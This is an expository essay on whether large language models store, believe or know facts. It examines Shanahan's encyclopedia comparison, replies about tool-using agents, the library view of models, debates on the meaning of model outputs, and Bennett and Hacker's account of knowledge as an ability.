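# Stored Knowledge and Belief in Language Models: The Encyclopedia Comparison

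## Storing, knowing and believing: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. These programs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who use or build them routinely say that a model "knows" things, such as the boiling point of water, the plot of *Hamlet* or the capital of France. Whether such statements are literally true is a question for the philosophy of mind and for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

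A reference book, a search engine, a language model and most adults can all supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Nobody doubts that the adults know it. Hardly anyone thinks the book does, although it may well be the more reliable source, and the search engine seems to be in much the same position, since it finds pages that other people wrote. The language model is harder to classify. It answers in sentences, as a person does, and can go on to answer questions about the Seine and the French parliament, but like the book, it is an artifact made out of other people's writing. Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others suspect a category error.

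Reference books and tracks in snow both contain information, in the sense that someone could learn a fact by examining them. The question is what a knower has that something that only contains information lacks, and whether a language model has it.

### Proposition, belief and knowledge

"Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that say the same thing. Philosophers call what a declarative sentence says a proposition, and a proposition can be true or false. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One person may hope that there is intelligent life around Alpha Centauri, while another doubts it and a third fears it. Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives this as the usual philosophical sense of the word. It sets aside the everyday associations that a believer is thinking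 about the proposition at the time or is uncertain of it, so a person's belief that they have a head counts.

Belief differs from hoping or imagining largely in the part it plays in action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Without the belief, her desire would give her no reason to walk to the fridge rather than anywhere else. A note on the table with the words "there is beer in the fridge" would not send anyone there until they read and believed it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this role a state must play to count as a belief, and about whether it must meet other conditions, but nearly all expect a belief to have some effect within the person or system that has it.

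Knowledge asks for more than belief. The analysis that most discussions start from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets it out, has three conditions. A subject S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody can know that it is. Sports fans whose team wins unexpectedly may say they "knew" it would lose, but most epistemologists treat that as exaggeration. The third condition is meant to exclude luck. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. Almost all epistemologists now think that the three conditions together are still not enough for knowledge. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot, and happens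 to find real water there under a rock. The traveller's belief was true and reasonable, but it was not knowledge. Philosophers have long disputed how to repair the analysis, but the dispute matters little for the encyclopedia, which already fails the second condition.

That argument needs the premise that knowing implies believing, which most philosophers accept. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, give two reasons for it. First, it is hard to see how someone could know that they have hands without believing it. Second, knowledge seems to be a matter of the mind fitting the world, and if a person does not believe some truth, their mind does not fit the world on that point.

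The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Colin Radford in 1966. In Rose and Schaffer's version, Kate has studied hard for a history test and has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", feeling that she is guessing. Radford held that the examinee in such cases knows the date but does not believe it. Ordinary speakers lean the same way. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel gave survey respondents five stories of this sort, a majority ascribed knowledge and only a minority ascribed belief.

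Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe it. She stored the date when she studied, it is presumably no accident that she wrote the right one, and the panic blocks only her recall. They compare her belief to the fragility of a carefully packed glass, which does not break when struck but is still fragile. When they reworded the stories to bring out this sense of belief, respondents' answers again agreed with the orthodox view.

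The exchange bears on machines, though neither side was discussing them. Both sides credit Kate with knowledge because she learned the date, retained it, and produced it as a result. If Radford is right, that may be enough for knowledge even without belief, and a language model comes closer to knowing than the orthodox view allows. If Rose and Schaffer are right, the relevant kind of belief is "information available to mind", so a model can have it only if it has a mind. A book has no mind, so its information is available only to its readers. Whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called a mind is part of the dispute, so this definition cannot settle whether it believes what it stores.

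Some epistemologists recognise a weaker, everyday sense of "know". In John Hawthorne's example, someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and the right answer seems to be the number who write "Vienna", whatever their grounds. This sense requires true belief but not justification, so an encyclopedia, which has no beliefs, still doesn't know anything. The example also shows how readily people, including researchers on language models, count right answers and call the total knowledge.

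### Beliefs already held and beliefs ready to form

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is actively thinking it, and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. The word "stored" suits standing beliefs well because, on a common view, the mind keeps a representation of the fact in memory and retrieves it when needed.

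However, people would agree to many things that they never stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will agree at once that there are fewer than nine, and also fewer than 4,117, but it seems far-fetched that the latter was already stored in memory. The epistemologist Robert Audi therefore distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but is not thinking about. A person with a disposition to believe does not have the belief yet but would form it on considering the matter. *Rational Belief*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Audi's book of that name, explains that such a disposition is more than the bare capacity to acquire a belief, which everyone has about nearly everything. A causal basis for the belief is already present, so the person need only think of the proposition to believe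 it. The reviewer finds the distinction elegant but says it needs more work.

Rose and Schaffer define dispositional belief more broadly than Audi does. They include truths of arithmetic that a person has never considered, and they accept that a normal human being may have infinitely many such beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is closer to Audi. Its example is that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which readers presumably did not believe in any full sense before they read the sentence. It offers the label "tacit belief" for such cases.

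Audi's distinction between already holding a belief and being disposed to form one is the more useful one for thinking about machines, because someone in either condition will promptly answer "yes" when asked. A language model's correct answer therefore does not by itself show that the model held a belief beforehand. The model may have formed the belief in response to the question, or it may only have been ready to produce certain words, which is less than either condition Audi described. Saying that the model has the fact "stored" is compatible with all three possibilities.

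### What training leaves in a language model

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. These weights (with some other adjustable numbers) are the model's parameters. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets them. The network takes in a stretch of text, cut into words or parts of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

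$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Suppose a training text begins "The capital of France is" and the half-trained network gives the next token, "Paris", a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, which here is about 1.6. The training procedure calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this on text that may run to trillions of words. If the probability of "Paris" later rises to 0.9, the error on this example falls to about 0.1.

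In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each token starts as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. As the text passes through the layers, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens to each list, drawing more from the more relevant ones. In "The capital of France is", the numbers at "is" reflect "capital" and "France" by the last layer, and the network converts them into a high probability for "Paris". If "France" is replaced with "Italy", the same weights produce "Rome".

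Training a language model leaves behind only adjusted numbers, called weights, with no sentences filed at particular addresses. You can delete a database's record for France without affecting its record for Italy, but many of the weights that help a model produce "Paris" also help it with recipes and grammar. Experimenters have nonetheless managed to change single facts by altering selected weights. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that this capacity is limited and that models also produce text found nowhere in the training material. That makes them different from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which really would work like an encyclopedia because it converses by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of ready-made replies.

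In 2019 Petroni and colleagues proposed a simple test, which many later studies adopted. A model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) object in *Defining Knowledge* that answers can change with the wording: a model might give "Berlin" here but "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". One successful wording is enough to pass the 2019 test. A teacher assumes that students who write "Vienna" as the capital of Austria would also do so if the question were worded differently, but for a language model this has to be checked.

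Fierro and colleagues suggest stricter definitions. In their minimal sense, a model believes a proposition if it assigns it high confidence compared with the alternatives. In a stronger sense, it must also believe everything that follows logically from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. The stronger sense is too demanding, because people who accept the axioms of arithmetic have beliefs about numbers without believing all the theorems. A looser version, which is probabilistic and covers only relevant consequences, seems more reasonable. For example, if a model's output puts Lionel Messi in a new football team, its other output should put him in that team's league and country.

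"The model" can refer to the parameters, a base model or an assistant. The parameters are a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Running the parameters produced by the first, predictive stage of training gives a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well add "What is the capital of Spain?", as if completing a quiz sheet. Developers then change the parameters by training the model further on example conversations and on human rankings of its responses. The result, together with the software that runs it, is an assistant. That software may include a search tool, so the fact in an answer can come from a web page instead of the parameters. People who say "it knows" usually mean the assistant, but the comparison with an encyclopedia fits the parameters best.

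The goal a language model was trained on does not fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts text because it was built to predict text. This inference also ignores the model's later training. Avoiding the fallacy does not establish that a model believes anything, but it means that the trained model itself needs to be examined.

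### Understanding and consciousness

Whether a language model understands words is a separate question. Sceptics argue that a system trained only on text is like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary in that same language, who goes from symbol to symbol without reaching the things they stand for. One reply is that names refer through chains of use that lead back to the things named, and that a model's output may join the chain. If so, "Paris" in the output refers to Paris. This would not show that the model has beliefs, because "Paris" in a printed atlas also refers to Paris and an atlas has no beliefs. If the reply fails, the case for belief is weaker, because a system with no internal states about Paris could hardly have beliefs about it. The answer may also differ between a base model and an assistant. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later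 training, because it rewards factual accuracy, can give internal states the function of representing the world, while training on prediction alone may not.

Only some theories of belief make it depend on consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, so believing something does not require being conscious at the time. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief, a few philosophers, including Declan Smithies, hold that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced. If they are right, a system that can never feel anything has no beliefs, however well it answers questions. Theories that define belief by its causes and its effects on reasoning and behaviour do not require feeling, so under them a model could have beliefs even if it feels nothing.

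## The encyclopedia argument and the replies to it

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, compared language models with encyclopedias in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which he wrote shortly after ChatGPT came out. He thought the new systems were so convincing that researchers needed to take more care with words such as "knows" and "believes".

In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built around a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan thinks Alice could reasonably say that both of them knew, but he doubts that "knew" has the same sense in the two cases.

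Bob understands that the question came from a person and that his answer will affect what she believes. He also has ways of finding out whether he is right, such as looking at a map, asking someone who has been there, or arguing it out with Alice. BOT works differently. A language model left to itself may not even answer a question, so the software around it places a short script above Alice's words, in which a clever AI agent tells a user what two plus two is and where Einstein was born. Alice's question becomes the next line of the script, and the model produces a likely continuation. (Developers now get this effect largely through further training.)

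Shanahan thinks that whatever we type, we are really asking a model which words are likely to come next in human writing. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it will fill in "the Shire". The first completion is true of the world and the second only of Tolkien's fiction, but the model did the same thing in both cases.

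In numbered steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A bare model, meaning the network and its parameters without any other software, only predicts which words are likely to follow a given text.
2. Knowing which words are likely to follow is different from knowing the fact that those words state.
3. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world, which is an essential part of telling truth from falsehood.
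4. A bare model has no access to the world, or to any other outside standard, against which to check its words.
5. So a bare model has no beliefs about the world and, since knowing requires believing, knows nothing about it.
6. A simple system such as BOT adds software for managing the conversation but no means of checking anything.
7. So BOT does not know that Burundi is south of Rwanda either.

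Shanahan uses a nursery rhyme to support step 2. Even if a bare model "knows" which words usually follow which, he argues, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" cannot be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known.

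Shanahan grants that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and adds that it may contain everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records. But if Alice said "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda", she would be using a figure of speech, and he thinks the same is true of saying that a bare model knows something. People often talk this way about gadgets. They say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, which does no harm because nobody tries to reason with the phone. Shanahan calls this taking the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's term for treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour.

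He regards it as a category error to ascribe beliefs to a bare model, but he thinks the idea of a whole system having beliefs makes sense, and that whether it has any depends on what it can do. For any system people actually talk to, the argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

### The ability to check and revise

Step 3 concerns a system's general abilities. Bob meets its condition if he is the kind of creature that changes its mind when evidence from the world shows it is wrong, even if he has never checked where Burundi is. Shanahan applies this condition to three kinds of system more elaborate than BOT.

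He first imagines a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits the model's parameters to keep its predictions accurate. He grants that this makes talk of belief more compelling, though only for the system as a whole. He still hesitates, because Alice is a language-using animal who shares a world with others of her kind, so more happens when she looks up Burundi than an update to a model of word sequences.

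Vision-language models take pictures as well as text. If one reports a dog in a photograph, it may be responding to a kennel, since dogs and kennels tend to appear together in the training pictures. Shanahan objects that the model's words are merely correlated with things, whereas ours are causally connected to them. He would be more comfortable speaking of belief if the system formed hypotheses about a picture, checked them and learned from its mistakes, but most systems of the time used models whose parameters stayed fixed. The kennel example is weaker evidence against belief than he suggests, because a person who sees a kennel and concludes there is a dog has a belief, even if it is false.

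His third case is SayCan, a robot that carries out household requests. When a user asks it to clear up a spill, its language model rates possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each action is at that moment, and the robot takes the action with the best combined score. SayCan engages with the physical world, but its language model learned from text alone, and the robot can say only a few things. A user might say that it "knew" there was a cup within reach, but Shanahan suspects that a wise engineer, if pressed, would be reluctant to say that the robot really understood the situation.

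Many readers took the paper to say that language models are *just* predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan denied this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) and regretted some of his wording. He had meant to raise a question about the use of words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy. "Language models do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for the milder claim that speaking of belief is not always appropriate when a model says something, even where it would be if a person said the same.

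The note arranges systems in a hierarchy, starting with the bare model, which does nothing by itself. Above it come simple chatbots, then models that take in images, then systems that can retrieve web pages or run computer code, and finally systems with real or simulated bodies. The word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each higher level. To illustrate what the lower levels lack, Shanahan gives the example of someone asking whether a pot across the room is full of water. A person can walk over, look in and report back, but a simple chatbot cannot. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, in which people find something out and adjust what they say and do.

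The clarification makes the argument more plausible but also weaker. Step 3 was a requirement that a system either met or failed, and it is now a matter of how far a word has moved from its original use. A word can move a long way and still apply literally. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and nobody now thinks it is a metaphor to call a machine one. Shanahan allows for this, predicting in the 2022 paper that living with these systems may change how people use "believes" and "thinks".

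### Agents that look things up and correct themselves

By 2026 the systems near the top of the hierarchy, which still contain a language model, are in everyday use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the art of putting a language model to work on specific tasks "harness engineering". Millière and Buckner describe the resulting agents as modular systems that connect a language model to external tools and databases. When the model's output includes a request to search the web or run a program, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A coding agent may write a program, test it, receive an error message, change the program and test it again before reporting to the user.

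Such an agent can do something much like looking into the pot. If someone asks whether a folder on a computer is empty, it can list the folder's contents and answer. It does not rely on what anyone has written about the folder, and its answer changes if the contents change. For this small part of the world, it seems to satisfy step 3 about as well as a person using the computer would.

Burundi is a harder case because the agent can only consult what others have written. But Alice also relied on a written source when she confirmed Bob's answer on Wikipedia in Shanahan's example, and most people who know where Burundi is have never been near it. If reading a reliable source is enough for her, relying on one cannot disqualify the agent. Shanahan's remaining reason is that Alice is human, with a human upbringing and evolutionary history. That may be a good reason to be careful with the word,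 but it has little to do with the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which was the original ground for step 3.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent can correct its answer without changing its model's parameters. Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. Suppose an agent's model was trained mostly on older text and tends to produce "Bujumbura". The agent searches, finds a recent page, answers "Gitega" and plans the rest of a travel itinerary accordingly. Unless it has saved a note, its next conversation starts from the old tendency, and developers release new versions of the largest models only at long intervals because training them is so expensive. The parameters are the part of the agent most like an encyclopedia, and they stay as out of date as a printed book even when the agent revises its claims during a task.

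This does not rule out belief in the agent. People with severe amnesia may accept a correction and forget it by the next day, and nobody infers that they believed nothing during the conversation. But it limits what we can conclude from the agents of 2026. They undermine step 6 for any system with tools, since such a system can check, but they do not affect steps 4 and 5, which concern the bare model. It is a further question whether the believer would be the agent or something inside it.

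### Is prediction all that a model does?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) attack step 1 most directly, in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They argue that a thing's function can change if people rework it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machinery. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers do not seem to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so the paper counts it as only a water displacer. The three philosophers think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes.

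They also argue that prediction alone doesn't explain what a model is good at. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the first is good at answering questions about 1970s pitchers and bad at describing how to whisk an egg. To explain the difference, we have to describe what each model has learned about its subject, or at least about how words go together in that subject.

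Shanahan discussed further training in 2022 and thought it changed little. Before such training, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a", about an invented politician, with either lavish praise or an obscenity. If the human raters prefer neutral answers, the trained model will produce something like "a well-known politician". In his view, the model is still being asked which words are likely to follow, but now from among those that raters would approve of. The two sides agree about what the training does but disagree about how to describe the result. Since his 2024 note disowns the word "just", little of the dispute remains. Even if a model's function is now to answer questions, that does not make it a believer, because pocket calculators have the same function.

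The "twinkle, twinkle" argument shows that knowing what words come next differs from knowing a fact about the world, but it does not show that a model has only the first kind of knowledge. A schoolchild can complete both the rhyme and the sentence about Rwanda from memory, and in the second case may also know some geography. Finding out whether something similar is true of a model requires examining what produces the two completions, and the rhyme gives no information about that.

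### What the encyclopedia proves

An encyclopedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda and does not know it. It follows that containing a fact is not enough for knowing it. This is a useful result, because it blocks a tempting inference from "the model has the fact stored" to "the model knows it". It does not follow that whatever contains facts knows nothing. A dead body has a heart, so having a heart is not enough for being alive, but plenty of things with hearts are alive. Bob presumably has the fact about Burundi stored in his brain, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that he knows it. (The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny that the *brain* knows anything, but they do not deny it of Bob.)

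The encyclopedia analogy shows that models lack knowledge only if models resemble encyclopedias in whatever respect makes encyclopedias lack it. The two plainly differ in several respects, some of which matter more than others.

One difference is that an encyclopedia gives every reader the same sentences, while a model can answer a question no one has asked before. This difference is the most striking to users but perhaps the least important. A pocket calculator can also multiply two numbers nobody has multiplied before, and few people think it believes the answer.

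Inference is a more important difference, because an encyclopedia does not combine its entries. If its entries on Burundi and Rwanda conflict, a reader has to notice. If a language model can get from "Burundi is south of Rwanda" to the direction a lorry should take from Kigali to Gitega, then the model itself is combining the stored fact with others, which is part of what people expect of a belief. Shanahan himself found it harder to say whether models reason than whether they believe. Logic does not depend on subject matter. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, one can work out that Gilfred is splonky without any access to squirgles. However, a model that gives consistent answers may have learned each of them separately from text, so experiments are needed to establish whether it inferred them.

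Action seems the most important of the three. Beliefs guide what people do to get what they want, whereas an encyclopedia does nothing with its entries. An agent that books transport might send a lorry south because of what its model has stored about Burundi, and would have sent it elsewhere if the stored information had been different. The information then affects what the system does without anyone having to read it. Millière and Buckner report Butlin's proposal that a system counts as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps, and they think many systems built on language models arguably qualify. They also note that the goals mostly come from the designers. That may count against such a system having desires of its own, but an agent pursuing other people's goals still needs to know how to achieve them.

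These differences do not establish that any model believes anything, but they do mean that the sceptic needs more than the encyclopedia comparison. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) put the whole burden of argument on the sceptic. They hold that if something converses coherently and seems to know about many topics, the reasonable default is to treat it as having a mind until there is a special reason not to. This default does not cover an encyclopedia, because an encyclopedia cannot converse. They apply it only to undemanding states such as belief and knowledge, and urge more caution about consciousness.

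Grzankowski and colleagues also warn against reading too much into language models' failures. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but the word may reach them as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is closer to an error of perception than of reasoning. People also fail in systematic ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

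The default is less secure than it looks. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing would sound like a believer whether or not it was one, so its fluency is weaker evidence of belief than the same fluency in a stranger's letters. Grzankowski and colleagues reply, correctly, that explanations of this kind do not conclusively rule out a mind. But good reasons for doubt are enough to overturn a default, even when they are not conclusive.

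### Language models as libraries

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that it is a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents. They group them with writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which compress the knowledge of millions into something usable, such as a price. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is interacting, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the paper's four authors, wrote in a blog post that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

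Farrell and colleagues say that the models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply generate text and images, whereas people and other animals perceive and act on a changing world and revise their picture of it as evidence comes in. That ability is close to Shanahan's step 3, and like him, they see no reason in principle why a machine could not have it one day. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeated that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

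The historical comparison is illuminating, but it cannot settle whether a model knows anything. A village schoolteacher also passes on what a culture has learned, and teachers have beliefs. Bob learned nearly everything he knows about Africa from other people. In this account, the teacher differs from the textbook in being able to revise a picture of the world, so the case against the models depends on the claim that they lack this ability. That claim was made about large models as such, and it is much less obvious for an agent that runs a test and revises its conclusion about a program.

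Defenders of the library view also have to explain why models behave so much like agents if they are not agents. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald call the view "bibliotechnism" and test it on one such behaviour, producing meaningful text. They first defend the view as well as they can.

Suppose a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The name refers to the poet, and the sentence has its meaning, because a person with beliefs and intentions wrote it. A printed copy of the sentence has derived meaning, which it gets from the original. So does a photocopy, even one made by accident. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, their text can have meaning only in this derived way. But models constantly produce new sentences, which have no original to get their meaning from.

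Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through two hypothetical programs simpler than a language model. The first prints a string of words picked at random from a library. Each word has derived meaning because the program copied it, but the string as a whole has none, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", because the words were combined by chance. The second program takes real sentences and swaps the names. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but seems to mean something. This program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, and that structure connects the copied words.

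Grammar alone would not be enough to make a new sentence intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a modern language model also passes on the intelligibility of its training text. It produces intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. A new sentence therefore inherits the meanings of its words from the training text, and the "glue" between them from the general intelligibility of that text.

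If this is right, BOT's answer can mean that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and be true, without BOT believing anything. A true and original answer in good English is then not evidence of belief by itself, which gives the library view considerable support.

### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem that their defence does not solve. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. But presumably no one had called him that before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

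In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes the picture using those names, so even the things named did not exist until the model made them. Lederman and Mahowald had not tested this systematically and assumed that models would succeed. That assumption now looks safe, because coding agents routinely write a new function, name it and later use the name to report a fault in it.

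A defender of the library view must find some human being from whom the new name gets its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The raters who helped to train the model.** They conjecture that models without this training could do the tasks nearly as well.
- **The model's creators.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that no one has ever thought about, because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's words meant anything.
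- **The user.** Whoever typed the request may intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random text generator happened to produce the same request, the reply would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader.** Perhaps words mean what readers would take them to mean. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but it has trouble explaining why letters blown in the sand mean nothing, since readers could understand those too.

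Their objections are not decisive. Anyone who thinks that meaning comes from people should expect it to vary with what people intend, so a defender could accept that the two teams' models differ. A defender could also say that the reply to a random request is as meaningless as the letters in the sand. In ordinary use there is nearly always a user with intentions, and that may be enough. But these replies make the theory more complicated and less useful for prediction. If we suppose that ChatGPT intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict how it will answer further questions about her. Knowing that the user had an intention helps much less in predicting those answers.

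Millière and Buckner also mention Pepp's proposal that introducing a new name might require only a primitive capacity to have a particular thing in mind, which falls short of belief and intention. This avoids ascribing beliefs to the model, but it gives up much of the original comparison, because a library does not have things in mind.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects the problem. If a model's words have no meaning, "Marion Starlight" does not refer to anyone. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", their intention determines whether they mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a model could determine this, partly because "bat" receives the same numbers either way. This is true only of the numbers a token starts with, because attention soon gives "bat" different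 numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This correction does not answer their broader argument that the numbers by themselves could stand for anything.

They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has derived meaning, but only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. They think readers only pretend that a model's sentences have meaning, usually to their own benefit. To show that models are not sensitive to intelligibility, they imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers' writing had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would give the same output as one trained on English. But a photocopier would also make the same copies in both communities, and those copies would have English meanings in one and English* meanings in the other. The disagreement is about whether a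 sentence that nobody wrote can inherit meaning from many sentences that people did write. Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program suggests that it can.

Lederman and Mahowald explain "Marion Starlight" using interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. The explanation must be simpler than its rivals and must also predict what the system would do in other circumstances. Apples have no desires, because gravity predicts more than the supposition that an apple wants to reach the ground. But supposing that a customer wants coffee predicts a great deal, and far more simply than cell biology could. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models in the naming tasks are more like the customer. Without claiming to have proved interpretationism, they conclude that anyone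 who gives it some chance of being true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs. They add that this would not make the models especially intelligent, since rabbits and spiders have beliefs too.

The Robespierre example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined with Robespierre, so the description does not clearly identify him, and readers may be supplying his name themselves. One test would be to rerun the conversation many times from the same point and ask each time who Marion Starlight was. Getting Robespierre every time would support the hypothesis that the model had a settled intention. If the answer were sometimes Saint-Just, the model had probably produced the description without having anyone in particular in mind. The coding agent is a better example, because its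 new name refers to a function that it can run, test and repair.

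## Earlier arguments that containing information is not knowing

Long before language models existed, philosophers asked how something can contain information without knowing it. Their examples were brains, fuel gauges, filing cabinets and library books. They thought a knower must have something more but disagreed about what, and a language model comes closer to meeting some of their criteria than others.

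### Knowledge as an ability

In "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), the philosopher Anthony Kenny warned against explaining what a person can do by crediting part of the person with the same power, as if there were a little man inside. Bennett and Hacker (2006) build on this warning in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*. They argue that a person knows things but the person's brain does not, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not, even though it needs them to fly. They call the mistake of crediting the brain with knowledge the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

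This rests on Bennett and Hacker's view that to know something is to be able to act in ways that one could not if one were ignorant of it. Someone who knows where the spare key is can fetch it, tell a neighbour about it and stop searching the drawers. More complex abilities show in more varied behaviour. The brain makes such abilities possible, but the person exercises them.

The neurophysiologist J. Z. Young had written that the brain contains knowledge just as books or computers do. Bennett and Hacker reply that the brain neither contains information as a book does nor possesses it as a person does. A book contains information because someone wrote it in a language. Nobody wrote anything in the brain, and there is no code in it, because a code exists only where people have agreed on conventions for encoding and decoding. A person possesses information by having the abilities that go with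 it, and the brain has none of those. Scientists can learn a great deal by examining a brain without the information being written in it, just as they can date a drought from the rings in a tree trunk without the date being written there.

This comparison is less favorable to language models than Shanahan's. He granted that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but by Bennett and Hacker's test the parameters may not contain knowledge even in that sense, because they are not sentences in any language. Engineers did agree on a file format for them, but the format only settles which number each string of digits stands for and has nothing to do with France. People get "Paris" out of the parameters by running a program on them, somewhat as they get a date out of a tree trunk by counting rings. The sentences that the model then prints are in English, so this objection does not apply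 to them. Like the encyclopedia, the tree is a better comparison for the parameters than for a running model.

Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, extend the argument to the vocabulary of cognitive science, including talk of "information-bearing states". They distinguish what thinking is from what must happen in a creature for it to think. Processing in the brain enables a person to remember Paris, but describing the processing does not explain what remembering is. Similarly, an experimenter who alters some weights and finds that a model now answers "Rome" has discovered something that the answer depends on. If knowledge is an ability, whether the model knew that the capital was Paris depends on everything it could do before the change.

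### Slide rules and half-beliefs

Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers think or remember, but for a different reason. They say such talk is only a manner of speaking, not a case of mistaking a part for a whole, since a computer is not part of a person. We store information in a computer as we do in a filing cabinet, and filing cabinets cannot remember anything. We get the results of a calculation from a computer as people once got them from a slide rule, without anyone or anything having calculated. To calculate in the literal sense, one must grasp many concepts, know and follow many rules, and understand the operations. They hold that computers do not and cannot do this.

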